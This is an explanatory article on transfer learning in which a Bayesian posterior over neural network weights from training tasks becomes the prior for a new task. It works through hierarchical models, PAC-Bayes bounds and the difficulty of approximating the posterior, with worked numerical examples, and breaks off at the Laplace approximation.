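# Using a posterior over neural network weights from training tasks as a prior for new tasks

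## What does it mean to use a posterior over weights as a prior?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output for each input depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually fits the weights to examples and produces a single setting, and anyone who wants to reuse the network on another problem usually starts training again from that setting. Bayesian training instead produces a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior, which reflects how well each possible setting accounts for the examples. This distribution can then serve as the prior, or starting assumption, for the next problem.

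Here, a task is a dataset (or the distribution it comes from) together with what the network has to predict. The prior comes from the training tasks and is used to learn the new task, which usually has little data. *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2024) uses medical images as its motivating example. Experts have to label these images by hand, so a hospital may have a few dozen or a few hundred labelled examples, while millions of labelled photographs of everyday objects are free to download.

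### The loss as a probability

We write the network as f(x; w), where x is the input and w is the list of all the weights. Training uses gradient descent to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the data. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

For each example, a classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, and the standard loss is −log of the probability it assigned to the correct one. An example contributes about 0.1 to the total loss if its correct label got probability 0.9, and 2.3 if it got 0.1. Summed over a dataset D, the loss equals −log p(D|w), where the likelihood p(D|w) is the probability of the observed labels if w were the right weights for the network.

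The prior p(w) is a distribution over the weights before anyone has seen D. The posterior p(w|D) is the distribution after taking D into account, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator does not depend on w. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign gives

−log p(w|D) = −log p(D|w) − log p(w) + constant

The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss, and the second penalises weights that the prior makes improbable. Minimising a loss plus a penalty therefore amounts to looking for the most probable weights under some prior.

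Most people who train networks do add such a penalty in the form of weight decay, which adds (α/2)‖w‖² to the loss and so pulls every weight towards zero. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ² for each weight has −log p(w) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + constant, which equals the weight decay penalty, up to the constant, when α = 1/σ². In this sense, *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) describes standard training as using a zero-mean isotropic prior, meaning one with equal spread in every direction.

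The match is exact for plain gradient descent. It fails for popular optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step separately and so change how strongly the penalty shrinks each weight, as *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out. AdamW, a variant introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), shrinks the weights in a separate step, outside the loss, so the weights it settles on need not minimise the loss plus a Gaussian penalty. *On the Overlooked Pitfalls of Weight Decay and How to Mitigate Them* (2020) argues that the Gaussian reading cannot explain why weight decay works in practice, because it presupposes real prior knowledge about the weights. That objection is fair for a Gaussian centred on zero, which hardly anyone holds as a belief, but it has less force against a prior whose centre or spread is learned from training tasks.

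### One setting of the weights, or many

Once there is a posterior, there are two ways to predict with it. The cheaper is to find the single setting with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate:

w_MAP = argmax_w p(w|D)

This is what minimising loss plus penalty aims at. The fuller way is model averaging, which uses every setting of the weights and counts each by its posterior probability:

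p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat ordinary training as a crude approximation to this integral that replaces the whole posterior with a single spike at the MAP estimate. If the posterior is a narrow spike, the approximation loses little. But a modern network usually has far more weights than its data can determine, so many different settings of the weights fit about equally well. Suppose two settings share the posterior equally, and on a new image one gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.2. The average, 0.55, reflects what the data support better than either prediction alone. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network, so Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues approximate it with ten settings drawn from the posterior, which takes ten times the compute per prediction.

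The prior also determines how a network generalises. Inductive bias is the general name for whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Wilson and Izmailov give it a precise form: the relative probabilities that a model assigns to different datasets before seeing any of them,

p(D) = ∫ p(D|w) p(w) dw

In this formula, the architecture affects p(D|w), and p(w) is the prior. Researchers have mostly worked on the architecture, for instance by building networks whose layers suit images. A learned prior changes p(w) without changing the architecture.

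### Passing the posterior on

Now let there be two datasets, D₁ from a training task and D₂ from the new task. Bayes' rule applied to both at once gives

p(w|D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₁, D₂|w) p(w) = p(D₂|w, D₁) p(D₁|w) p(w)

If D₁ carries no further information about D₂ once the weights are known, then p(D₂|w, D₁) is just p(D₂|w). The remaining factors, p(D₁|w) p(w), are proportional to the posterior from the first task, so

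p(w|D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂|w) p(w|D₁)

This is the updating identity, and it has the form of Bayes' rule for D₂ alone, with p(w|D₁) as the prior. In terms of losses, training minimizes the new task's loss plus the penalty −log p(w|D₁), and the old data can be discarded. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) bases a well-known method on this observation. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) surveys the methods that descend from it, which repeat the step for each further task. If the calculation is exact, the order of the tasks makes no difference, as *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) notes.

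Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues argue that a prior can be made from data, even though a prior is supposed to come before the data, because it only has to come before the *new* data. A problem arises only if the same labelled examples are used in both the prior and the likelihood.

The derivation assumes that the same w produced both D₁ and D₂, which is more demanding than it looks. If so, reusing the posterior gives exactly the same result as fitting both datasets together. If the tasks need different weights, exact Bayesian updating will produce a compromise between them.

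Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, show this with a model that has a single parameter, the mean of a stream of noisy numbers. The first 110 observations scatter around −1 and the next 110 around +1. The updating rule is exact, but the model allows only one mean and the data have two, so after all 220 observations the estimate is near 0, which describes neither task. The posterior is also narrow. With noise of standard deviation 1 and a vague initial prior, their formula gives a posterior standard deviation of about 0.07, so both true means lie about fifteen standard deviations from the estimate. More data from the second task would move the estimate toward +1 only slowly, and after 1,000 observations from that task it would still be about 0.8.

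### A starting point, a centre, or a centre with a spread

A full posterior is the most one can carry over from a training task, but in practice people carry over less. Harvey and colleagues arrange the options in a useful order. Let μ be the weights learned on the training task.

| What carries over | Training starts at | Penalty on the new task | Corresponding prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A starting point | μ | (α/2) Σ wᵢ² | Centre 0, equal spread |
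| A centre | μ | (α/2) Σ (wᵢ − μᵢ)² | Centre μ, equal spread |
| A centre and a spread | μ | ½ Σ (wᵢ − μᵢ)² / sᵢ² | Centre μ, variance sᵢ² for each weight |

The first row is ordinary fine-tuning, in which training resumes from the pretrained weights on the new data. In *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) pointed out that this is odd, because training starts at μ on the grounds that μ is a good set of weights, but weight decay then pulls the weights away from it towards zero. They proposed the second row as the standard baseline instead. In the third row, each weight has its own tolerance for moving away from μ, which is small where the training task determined the weight precisely and large where it did not. A full covariance matrix Σ also accounts for correlations between weights, and gives the penalty ½ (w − μ)ᵀ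 Σ⁻¹ (w − μ).

A network with one weight can illustrate the difference between a starting point and a prior. Suppose the training task left the weight at 1, and the new task's loss is ½(w − 4)², which has its minimum at 4. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 reduces the distance to 4 by a tenth at each step. It comes within 0.1 of the minimum after 33 steps if it starts at 1 and after 47 if it starts at −10, but it converges to 4 from either start.

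Now drop the head start and use a Gaussian prior with centre 1 and variance s². The objective becomes

½(w − 4)² + (w − 1)²/(2s²)

and its minimum lies at

w = (4 + 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²)

With s² = ½, the minimum moves to 2, and training reaches it from any starting point. With s² = 0.01, the minimum is 1.03, barely different from the old value. With s² = 100, the prior has little effect and the minimum is 3.97. More data also weakens the prior's influence. If a hundred examples each contribute the same loss, the minimum with s² = ½ is 3.94 instead of 2, so the choice of prior matters most when the new task has few examples.

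The posterior's spread becomes useful when there is more than one weight, because it can differ between them. Suppose both weights were 1 after the training task and the new task's loss would move both to 4, but the training task depended heavily on the first weight and not at all on the second. Variances of 0.01 and 100 would keep the first at 1.03 and let the second move to 3.97. A prior with equal variances would restrict both weights equally, so it could not keep the first near 1 while letting the second move close to 4. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found this problem in networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, where each task shuffled the images' pixels in a different fixed way. Penalizing changes to every weight equally limited the damage to the old task but prevented the network from learning the new one properly. When they instead set each weight's penalty using an estimate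 of how much the old task depended on it, the network learned the new task and retained the old one. They wanted to prevent forgetting, which is not the concern here, but their finding that an equal penalty can obstruct new learning applies directly.

### Why starting points still matter

The one-weight example makes initialisation look nearly worthless. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues similarly argue that good optimisation should reach the same solution from any starting point, "barring local minima with identical training loss". Real networks usually fall under that exception, so initialisation can still affect which solution training reaches.

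Training rarely runs to the minimum. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) puts the usual length of fine-tuning for language models at two to five passes through the data. In the example above, four steps from 1 bring the weight to 2.03, almost exactly where the prior with s² = ½ put it. Stopping early works as an unstated prior centred on the starting point, and Li and colleagues describe it as an implicit inductive bias. But how far each weight moves depends on the step size, the number of steps and the steepness of the *new* task's loss, not on which weights the training task needed.

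The loss can also have many minima. For example, with two weights, the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 4)² is zero along an entire line. Gradient descent ends at the point on the line nearest to where it started, which is (2, 2) from (0, 0) and (3.5, 0.5) from (3, 0). *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) shows more generally that when a network is replaced by its linear approximation around the starting weights, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit closest to those weights. A very weak prior centred on the starting weights would select the same point.

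Real networks are not linear, but there is evidence of something similar. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, trained pairs of image networks on the same new task. On a dataset of photographs, pairs that started from the same pretrained weights finished about 193 units apart in weight space, and the loss did not rise along the straight line between them. Pairs that started from random weights finished about 815 apart, and the loss clearly rose between them. On chest X-rays the distances were much closer, 200 for pretrained starts and 255 for random ones. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, in which changing a single weight early in training leads to a different minimum. But stability varied greatly between tasks,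 and more pretraining reduced it for some language models.

So a prior does not replace a good starting point. Li and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Grachten and Chacón, who pulled the weights towards their pretrained values but started training from random ones. They found that the network behaved much like one trained from scratch. If the loss had a single minimum, the starting point could not have mattered. This is why training starts at μ in all three rows of the table.

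### What has to be settled first

The most basic doubt is whether one set of weights can serve both tasks, and the usual answer is that it can't quite. One can widen the posterior before reusing it, as Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues do, or give each task its own weights drawn from a shared distribution, as *Hierarchical Bayesian Neural Networks with Informative Priors* (Wiecki, 2018) does for a very small network.

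Using the posterior as a prior also requires computing it. Farquhar (2019), in *A Unifying Bayesian View of Continual Learning*, remarks that this is the hard part, since the exact posterior of a neural network is intractable. The new task's prior therefore has to be an approximation, and a poor one can rule out weights that the task needs.

*On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (2025), which uses a posterior as a prior in models of the forces between atoms, calls the use of priors to carry knowledge forward "very underutilized". Harvey and colleagues compared the method with well-tuned fine-tuning on five image datasets, and the gain in accuracy ranged from zero to more than eight percentage points.

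## Why should training tasks shape the prior for a new task?

A learned prior is legitimate as long as it is independent of the labelled examples in the new task's likelihood. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues add that any informative prior already reflects beliefs shaped by earlier data.

The condition prevents the same data from being counted more than once. Suppose five measurements of some quantity average 1.8, and each has noise variance 1. With no prior information, the posterior has mean 1.8 and variance 1/5 = 0.2. If this posterior is then used as a prior for the same five measurements, the mean stays at 1.8 but the variance falls to 0.1, as if there had been ten measurements. A third pass lowers the variance to 0.067, although no new information has arrived. Training tasks do not cause this problem, because they supply different examples.

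Without training tasks, one can learn a prior by splitting the new task's data. *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (Pentina and Lampert, 2013) describes a method by Parrado-Hernández and colleagues that fits the prior to one part of the data and the predictor to the other. But this leaves fewer examples for fitting the predictor, and the new task has few to begin with.

A learned prior is permissible if it is independent of the new task's labels, but it helps only if the training tasks provide information about the new task's weights. How much they provide depends on how the tasks are related. A prior fitted to share prices, for example, would be independent of the labels on a set of X-rays but useless for predicting them.

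### Pooled and hierarchical models

The simplest assumption is that one setting of the weights serves every task. Multiplying the likelihoods of all the training datasets then gives the pooled posterior:

p(w|D₁, …, Dₙ) ∝ p(w) ∏ⱼ p(Dⱼ|w)

Peltonen (2019), in the university lecture *Transfer learning*, warns that this may work poorly even when the inputs have the same distribution in every task, because the boundary between the classes can still differ. Kovač (2005), in *Multitask Learning for Bayesian Neural Networks*, reports that Ghosn and Bengio trained networks to predict the stock returns of 35 companies, treating each company as a task. Networks that shared all their weights across companies did markedly worse than networks that shared only some, and sometimes worse than networks that shared none.

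A hierarchical model gives each task its own weights wⱼ and assumes that they all come from a shared distribution p(w|α). The prior parameters α, for example a mean and a covariance, are unknown and have a broad prior of their own. Lacoste, Oreshkin and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Multitask Transfer Learning*, write the posterior as

p(w₁, …, wₙ, α|D₁, …, Dₙ) ∝ p(α) ∏ⱼ p(wⱼ|α) p(Dⱼ|wⱼ)

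The training data determine each task's weights, and the weights of all the tasks together determine α. The prior for a new task is then p(w|α), averaged over the values of α that remain plausible. Lacoste and colleagues instead use only the most probable α, arguing that data from many tasks will outweigh the initial p(α).

Kovač explains the statistical idea behind such models with blood pressure readings from heart patients in three hospitals. Each reading is the sum of an overall mean, a deviation for the hospital and a deviation for the patient, so the total variance splits into variance between hospitals and variance within them. The hospital deviations can be treated as fixed unknowns if only these three hospitals are of interest, but predicting for other hospitals in the country requires treating the three as a random sample. The variance between hospitals then indicates how far a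 new hospital's mean is likely to be from the overall mean.

The pooled posterior leaves out that variance. With N observations of noise variance σ² and a vague initial prior, the posterior variance is σ²/N, which goes to zero as N grows, however much the tasks differ. This correctly measures how well the data determine the overall average, but a new task differs from that average by some amount, and more data from the old tasks won't reduce the difference. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues make the same point about pretraining: more data concentrates the posterior around the best weights for the pretraining task, but doesn't make us equally certain about the best weights for another task.

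### Four tasks and a fifth

Suppose a model has one weight, the mean of a stream of noisy numbers with variance 1. Four training tasks have 100 observations each, with observed means of 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4.

The pooled model treats these as 400 observations of one mean. Its posterior is a Gaussian with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.05. This would be much too narrow as a prior for a fifth task, because two of the four training tasks have means eight standard deviations from its centre.

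The hierarchical prior takes three steps:

1. The variance of the four observed means, with a divisor of 3, is 0.113. Peltonen's lecture uses this formula to set the prior's spread.
2. Some of that scatter is noise, because a mean of 100 observations has variance 0.010 even if the tasks are identical. Subtracting it leaves 0.103 as the variance between tasks.
3. Four tasks do not determine the centre exactly. The variance of their average is 0.113/4 = 0.028, and adding it gives 0.132.

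The prior for the fifth task is therefore about N(1.0, 0.132), with a standard deviation of 0.36. Suppose the fifth task has five observations that average 1.8. Each estimate below weights the prior mean and this average by the inverse of their variances. The last column shows the estimates for 100 observations instead of five, with the same average.

| Prior for the fifth task | Estimate from 5 observations | Estimate from 100 observations |
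|---|---|---|
| Pooled, N(1.0, 0.0025) | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Hierarchical, N(1.0, 0.132) | 1.32 | 1.74 |
| No prior | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Under the pooled prior, new data barely change the estimate. Even 100 observations, as many as each training task had, move it only a fifth of the way from the prior mean to their average. The hierarchical prior pulls the noisy average of five observations towards what is typical for these tasks, and its influence shrinks as data accumulate.

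The hierarchical variance is about 53 times the pooled one, which is a reason to widen a reused posterior with a scaling factor λ. But the 53 is specific to this example. With 10,000 observations per task and the same four means, the pooled variance would be 0.000025 and the hierarchical one 0.142, so the factor would be about 5,700. If the four tasks had agreed exactly, the right factor would have been about 1. Tasks agree on some of a network's weights and differ on others, so a single λ for all of them is a compromise.

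The hierarchical prior is unreliable with so few tasks. A standard 95% confidence interval for the variance of the observed means runs from 0.036 to 1.58, and across that range the estimate for the fifth task goes from 1.12 to 1.73. With only one training task, the formula in step 1 divides by zero, since one task gives no information about how much tasks differ. Anyone who pretrains on one large dataset and treats it as one task therefore has to choose λ another way. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues choose it by accuracy on held-out examples from the new task.

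### When tasks are exchangeable

The calculation assumed that the fifth task resembles the first four in the way they resemble each other. Statisticians call the underlying assumption exchangeability. Tasks are exchangeable if, before seeing their data, one would assign the same probabilities to their weights after shuffling the tasks' labels. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that if this holds for an endless sequence of tasks, their joint distribution must have the form

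p(w₁, …, wₙ) = ∫ p(α) ∏ⱼ p(wⱼ|α) dα

which is the hierarchical model. So anyone who cannot tell the tasks apart in advance is committed to some model of this kind, though the theorem leaves the shape of p(w|α) open.

The pooled model makes a stronger assumption, that individual examples are exchangeable across tasks, as if moving a patient's record from one hospital's dataset to another's would make no difference. The hierarchical model assumes only that examples are exchangeable within a task and that whole tasks are exchangeable with each other.

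Knowledge about a task can break exchangeability. If the fifth hospital treats only children, or an investigator picked it because its results looked odd, the other four are a poor guide to it. Kovač summarises two remedies by Bakker and Heskes. One lets the prior mean depend on known features of each task, so the tasks only have to be exchangeable given those features. The other, for tasks that fall into clusters, replaces the single Gaussian with several.

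The weights also have to correspond across tasks. Peltonen points out that transferring a prior weight by weight makes sense only if each input feature means roughly the same thing in every task and comes in the same order. The hidden units of a neural network have no natural order, so two networks trained separately can compute the same function with their units shuffled. Averaging their weights would then combine unrelated quantities.

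### Baxter's environment of tasks

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011, first published in 2000), Baxter asks how many tasks and examples a learner needs. In the model, the learner's environment consists of all possible tasks and a probability distribution Q over them. The learner receives n training tasks drawn at random from Q, with m examples of each, and later faces new tasks from the same Q. One of Baxter's examples is face recognition, where recognising each person's face is a separate task.

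A prior over weights normally records someone's opinion, and no fact would make it right or wrong. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, an overview written in the late 1990s, calls the task distribution Q an objective prior because one can draw samples from it. The training tasks are those samples, so using them to choose a prior is ordinary estimation. Baxter (1997), in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Learning to Learn via Multiple Task Sampling*, showed that a Bayesian learner can infer the true prior from sufficiently many tasks, provided the true prior is among the candidates.

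Baxter's main application is a network whose early layers compute k features of the input with W weights that all tasks share. Each task then adds k output weights of its own. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed per task grows in proportion to

k + W/n

The training tasks share the examples needed to learn the W shared weights, but each task needs its own examples to learn its k output weights. With k = 100 and W = 1,000,000, the expression k + W/n is 1,000,100 for a single task, 10,100 per task for n = 100 tasks, and 200 per task for 10,000 tasks. A new task that uses the learned features needs a number of examples proportional to k alone. These figures omit constant factors, so only their ratios are meaningful.

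The Bayesian version has the same form. Baxter measures the extra information that a learner needs to predict m examples of each task, compared with someone who already knows the true distributions. Per task, this comes to about

(log m / 2) × (a + b/n)

where a is the number of parameters specific to a task and b the number that all tasks share. Someone who knew the true prior would pay only (log m / 2) × a, so not knowing it costs b/n extra, and this vanishes as tasks accumulate. Here the b shared parameters are identical in every task. In the terms of the four-task example, their variance between tasks is zero, and the ideal prior is infinitely narrow for them and wide for the other a.

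The number of tasks is the harder requirement. For the features to work on new tasks as well as on the training tasks, Baxter's bound requires the number of tasks to grow in proportion to W too. His general theorem requires at least 64/ε² tasks and 64/ε² examples of each, where ε is the allowed gap between the loss on the training data and the expected loss on new tasks. For a gap of 0.1, that is 6,400 tasks with 6,400 examples each, before accounting for the complexity of the network. These numbers are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. Baxter and Bartlett trained a measure of similarity between images on 400 Japanese characters, then successfully used it to learn 2,600 other characters.

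That experiment also suggests how people with one large dataset can get multiple training tasks from it. Baxter remarks that a single problem with many classes can often be treated as an environment of tasks, since recognising each class can count as a task.

Two limits remain even with plenty of training tasks. The guarantee covers the average loss over the environment, so individual tasks can still go badly. If the average loss is 0.05, up to one new task in ten can still have a loss of 0.5 or more. The learner can also choose only among the biases its designer made available. If the environment has no small set of useful features, a search for one will return poor features. Baxter argues in defence that guessing that good features exist is much easier than guessing what they are.

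### Guarantees for a learned prior

Baxter's theorems cover the worst case over a whole family of models. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead give a guarantee that depends on the data and on the particular prior. The basic bound for one task is due to McAllester. Let P be a prior chosen without looking at the task's m examples, and let Q be any distribution over the weights chosen after looking at them. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

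er(Q) ≤ êr(Q) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + log(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ]

Here êr(Q) is the average loss on the m examples for networks drawn from Q, and er(Q) is their expected loss on fresh examples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. Researchers in this field call Q a posterior even when it does not come from Bayes' rule.

With 2,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound adds 0.50 to the training loss when the divergence is 1,000 and 0.17 when it is 100. A prior that lies close to good weights therefore gives a stronger guarantee, though the guarantee is valid even when the prior is bad.

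Pentina and Lampert extended this to priors learned from other tasks by treating the prior itself as the unknown. They begin with a distribution H₀ over possible priors, the hyperprior, and use the training tasks to turn it into another distribution H, the hyperposterior. If the priors are Gaussian, H is a distribution over their means and covariances, much like the posterior over α in the hierarchical model. Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, proved a version that is easier to read term by term. For n training tasks, with mᵢ examples in task i,

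er(H) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ êrᵢ
  + (1/n) Σᵢ √[ (KL(H‖H₀) + E KL(Qᵢ‖P) + log(2nmᵢ/δ)) / (2(mᵢ − 1)) ]
  + √[ (KL(H‖H₀) + log(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ]

The left side is the expected loss on a new task from the same environment when the learner uses a prior P drawn from H. The first term on the right is the average training loss over the n tasks.

The second term accounts for the finite data in each task. It grows with the distance from the prior to each task's posterior Qᵢ, averaged over priors drawn from H (the E in the formula). Adding examples to the tasks shrinks this term, but adding more tasks does not.

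The last term accounts for the finite number of training tasks and shrinks only with more of them, roughly as 1/√n. Similarly, in the four-task example, more observations per task would have removed the noise of 0.010, but only more tasks could have reduced the 0.028 that came from not knowing the centre.

A weakness of Amit and Meir's bound is that KL(H‖H₀) also appears in the second term, where it does not shrink as the number of tasks grows. In *PACOH*, Rothfuss, Fortuin and colleagues (2020) proved a bound in which the entire contribution of KL(H‖H₀) goes to zero as the number of tasks grows. Their bound also covers unbounded losses, which matters because the standard classification loss, −log of the probability given to the correct label, is unbounded.

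They also connect these guarantees to Bayes' rule. For a given prior, the distribution Q that minimises a PAC-Bayes bound of the form they use is proportional to the prior times an exponential of the negative training loss. With −log probability as the loss and a suitable constant, Q is the Bayesian posterior. The bound then favours priors under which the training datasets were probable, as measured by p(D), which Wilson and Izmailov use to define inductive bias. *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms* (2024) extends the theory to methods that carry over something other than a prior, which the earlier bounds did not cover.

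All these results assume that the new task comes from the same environment as the training tasks. If it does not, their guarantees do not apply.

### The bound as a training objective

Amit and Meir also trained networks to minimise their bound. In one experiment, each task was to recognise handwritten digits, with the ten labels shuffled differently in each task. They learned the prior from five tasks with 60,000 examples each, and each new task had 2,000 examples. The best version of their method had an error rate of 0.75% on new tasks, compared with 2.27% for the better of two ways of training from scratch.

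The number of training tasks mattered, as the theory suggests. A prior from one or two tasks gave worse results than training from scratch, while a prior from three or more gave better results. In a second experiment, each task moved some of the pixels to new positions. The more the tasks differed from each other, the more training tasks it took before the prior helped.

The method also learned sensible spreads without any specification of which layers to keep fixed. When the labels changed between tasks, the prior was narrow for the early layers and wide for the output layer. When the pixels changed, the pattern reversed. By contrast, centring the prior on the average weights of separately trained networks gave 2.72% errors in the first experiment, about the same as no transfer.

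These results are weaker evidence for the bounds than they first appear. Minimising Pentina and Lampert's earlier bound gave an error rate of 82.8% because its complexity terms outweighed the training loss, so a bound's tightness clearly matters when it is used as an objective. But Amit and Meir also tried an objective from an ordinary hierarchical Bayesian model, which has no such guarantee, and its error rate was 0.85%. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning a centre and a spread from several tasks, whichever objective is used to learn them.

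### How tight the bounds are

For a long time, bounds for deep networks were vacuous, meaning too loose to rule anything out. *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable* (2025) gives the example of a guarantee that the error is below 200%. Informative bounds now exist for fairly small image classifiers with large training sets and for some language models, and all the cases the paper cites use PAC-Bayes methods. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) seeks informative bounds for networks that learn several tasks together.

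Part of the looseness comes from the square root. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025) develops bounds that avoid this and are much tighter when the training loss is close to zero, as it usually is for large networks. If the quantity under the root is 0.01, the root adds 0.1 to the bound, whereas a fast-rate bound adds on the order of 0.01.

With few training tasks, the number of tasks is the bigger obstacle. Even with zero training loss, unlimited data for each task and H equal to H₀, the last term of Amit and Meir's bound at 95% confidence is 0.81 for 5 tasks, 0.58 for 10, 0.20 for 100 and 0.07 for 1,000. Their experiments used five and ten training tasks, so the bound could not have guaranteed error rates close to those they measured. Rothfuss and colleagues report experiments in which as few as five tasks were enough to learn a useful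 prior. Their bound does not support this result, because with five tasks the part that depends on the confidence level is already 1.34, more than the largest possible loss on a scale from 0 to 1.

Better mathematics can close only part of this gap. Suppose learning fails completely on 45% of the tasks in an environment and succeeds perfectly on the rest. It would succeed on all of five randomly chosen tasks with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5%. So five successes cannot rule out such an environment at 95% confidence, and no bound that assumes only random sampling of tasks can guarantee an average loss much below 0.45. After 100 successes, this limit falls to 0.03.

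## Why is the posterior over a network's weights hard to compute and store?

In the four-task example, we could compute the posterior in a few lines of arithmetic because the model had one weight and everything was Gaussian. A neural network has millions of weights, and its output depends on them nonlinearly, so no formula gives its posterior exactly. The posterior has to be approximated in a form that a computer can store and evaluate quickly.

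### The normalising integral

Bayes' rule divides by the integral p(D), which averages the likelihood over all the weights the prior allows. Computing this average on a grid with ten values per weight takes ten billion evaluations for a network with ten weights, and 10¹⁰⁰ for one with a hundred. Drawing weights at random from the prior works no better, because nearly all draws fit the data badly and the rare good ones dominate the average.

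Gradient descent can find the MAP estimate without computing the integral. Sampling algorithms need only a function proportional to the posterior, as *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) points out. A reused posterior does not have to be normalised either, because its constant does not change which weights minimise the new task's loss plus penalty.

But training on the new task requires log p(w|D₁), up to that constant, at every w reached during training. Computing this exactly means running the network over all of D₁ each time, which amounts to training on both datasets together. Discarding the old data requires a compact formula to replace it.

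### Size

The usual choice is a Gaussian, which has a mean and a covariance matrix. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 23.5 million weights apart from its final layer, and its covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of them:

- Full matrix: (23.5 million)² ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁴ numbers
- Half of it, which is enough because the matrix is symmetric: 2.76 × 10¹⁴ numbers
- Storage for that half: 2.2 petabytes at 8 bytes per number, or 1.1 petabytes at 4 bytes

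*Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2025) notes that inverting the matrix or sampling from the Gaussian often takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. Here that is on the order of 10²² operations.

A low-rank covariance takes far less space than a full one. Storing a mean and a variance for each weight, plus five joint directions, takes 7 × 23.5 million = 164.5 million numbers, or 0.66 gigabytes at 4 bytes each. Half the full covariance matrix takes about 1.7 million times as much space at the same precision.

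The saving comes from dropping most of the correlations between weights, which can be costly. Suppose two weights affect the output only through their sum, the training loss is 50(w₁ + w₂ − 4)², and each weight has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The inverse of the posterior covariance is then

[ 101  100 ]
[ 100  101 ]

Each weight has a posterior variance of 0.50, and the two are strongly negatively correlated. A diagonal approximation that keeps only the two entries of 101 gives each weight a variance of 1/101, or about 0.01. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 from the posterior mean leaves their sum unchanged, so the training loss stays the same. The penalty for this move is 1 under the exact posterior and 101 under the diagonal approximation. Used as a prior for a new task, the diagonal approximation would therefore discourage a change that does not affect the old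 task's loss. A diagonal plus one joint direction represents this posterior exactly, which is why storing a few directions can be worthwhile.

### Many separate peaks

A network's posterior has many peaks, unlike a Gaussian, which has one, and some of these peaks are copies of each other. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) defines a weight-space symmetry as a transformation T of the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged, so that f(x; T(w)) = f(x; w) for every input x. Reordering the hidden units of a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, is one example. A layer of ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, and under a prior with equal spread in every direction, each ordering gives a peak of the same height.

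Many networks also have a scaling symmetry. If a hidden unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. Good solutions therefore lie along long curved ridges, which a Gaussian fits poorly.

As noted earlier, shuffled units make it risky to average weights across tasks. Take a network with two hidden units,

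f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x)

Suppose training on one task ends at a = (1, 3), b = (2, 0.5), and training on a second, identical task ends at a = (3, 1), b = (0.5, 2). Both networks output 2.35 at x = 1. Averaging their weights gives a = (2, 2), b = (1.25, 1.25), and the network with these weights outputs 3.39. A hierarchical model fitted to the two solutions would be centred on a bad function and would estimate a large variance between tasks, even though the tasks are identical.

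One remedy is to align the units before comparing weights. *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (2023) shows two approximate posteriors that have different weights but produce nearly the same functions, and finds that interpolating between aligned posteriors still gives good approximations. A simpler remedy is to start every task from the same pretrained weights, which Neyshabur and colleagues found tends to keep the solutions close together.

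The copies can cause problems even for a single task, although a Gaussian around any one of them describes the same functions. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2024) showed that permutations bias the single-peaked approximations that variational inference usually fits, and that this bias worsens predictions. The paper also introduced an approximation that treats all orderings alike, and proved that it fits the true posterior strictly better.

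### Four ways to approximate the posterior

**The Laplace approximation** starts from a network trained in the ordinary way. At the MAP estimate the objective has zero slope, so nearby it rises approximately like a quadratic bowl, and a quadratic −log density is a Gaussian:

p(w|D) ≈ N(w_MAP, (H + I/σ²)⁻¹)

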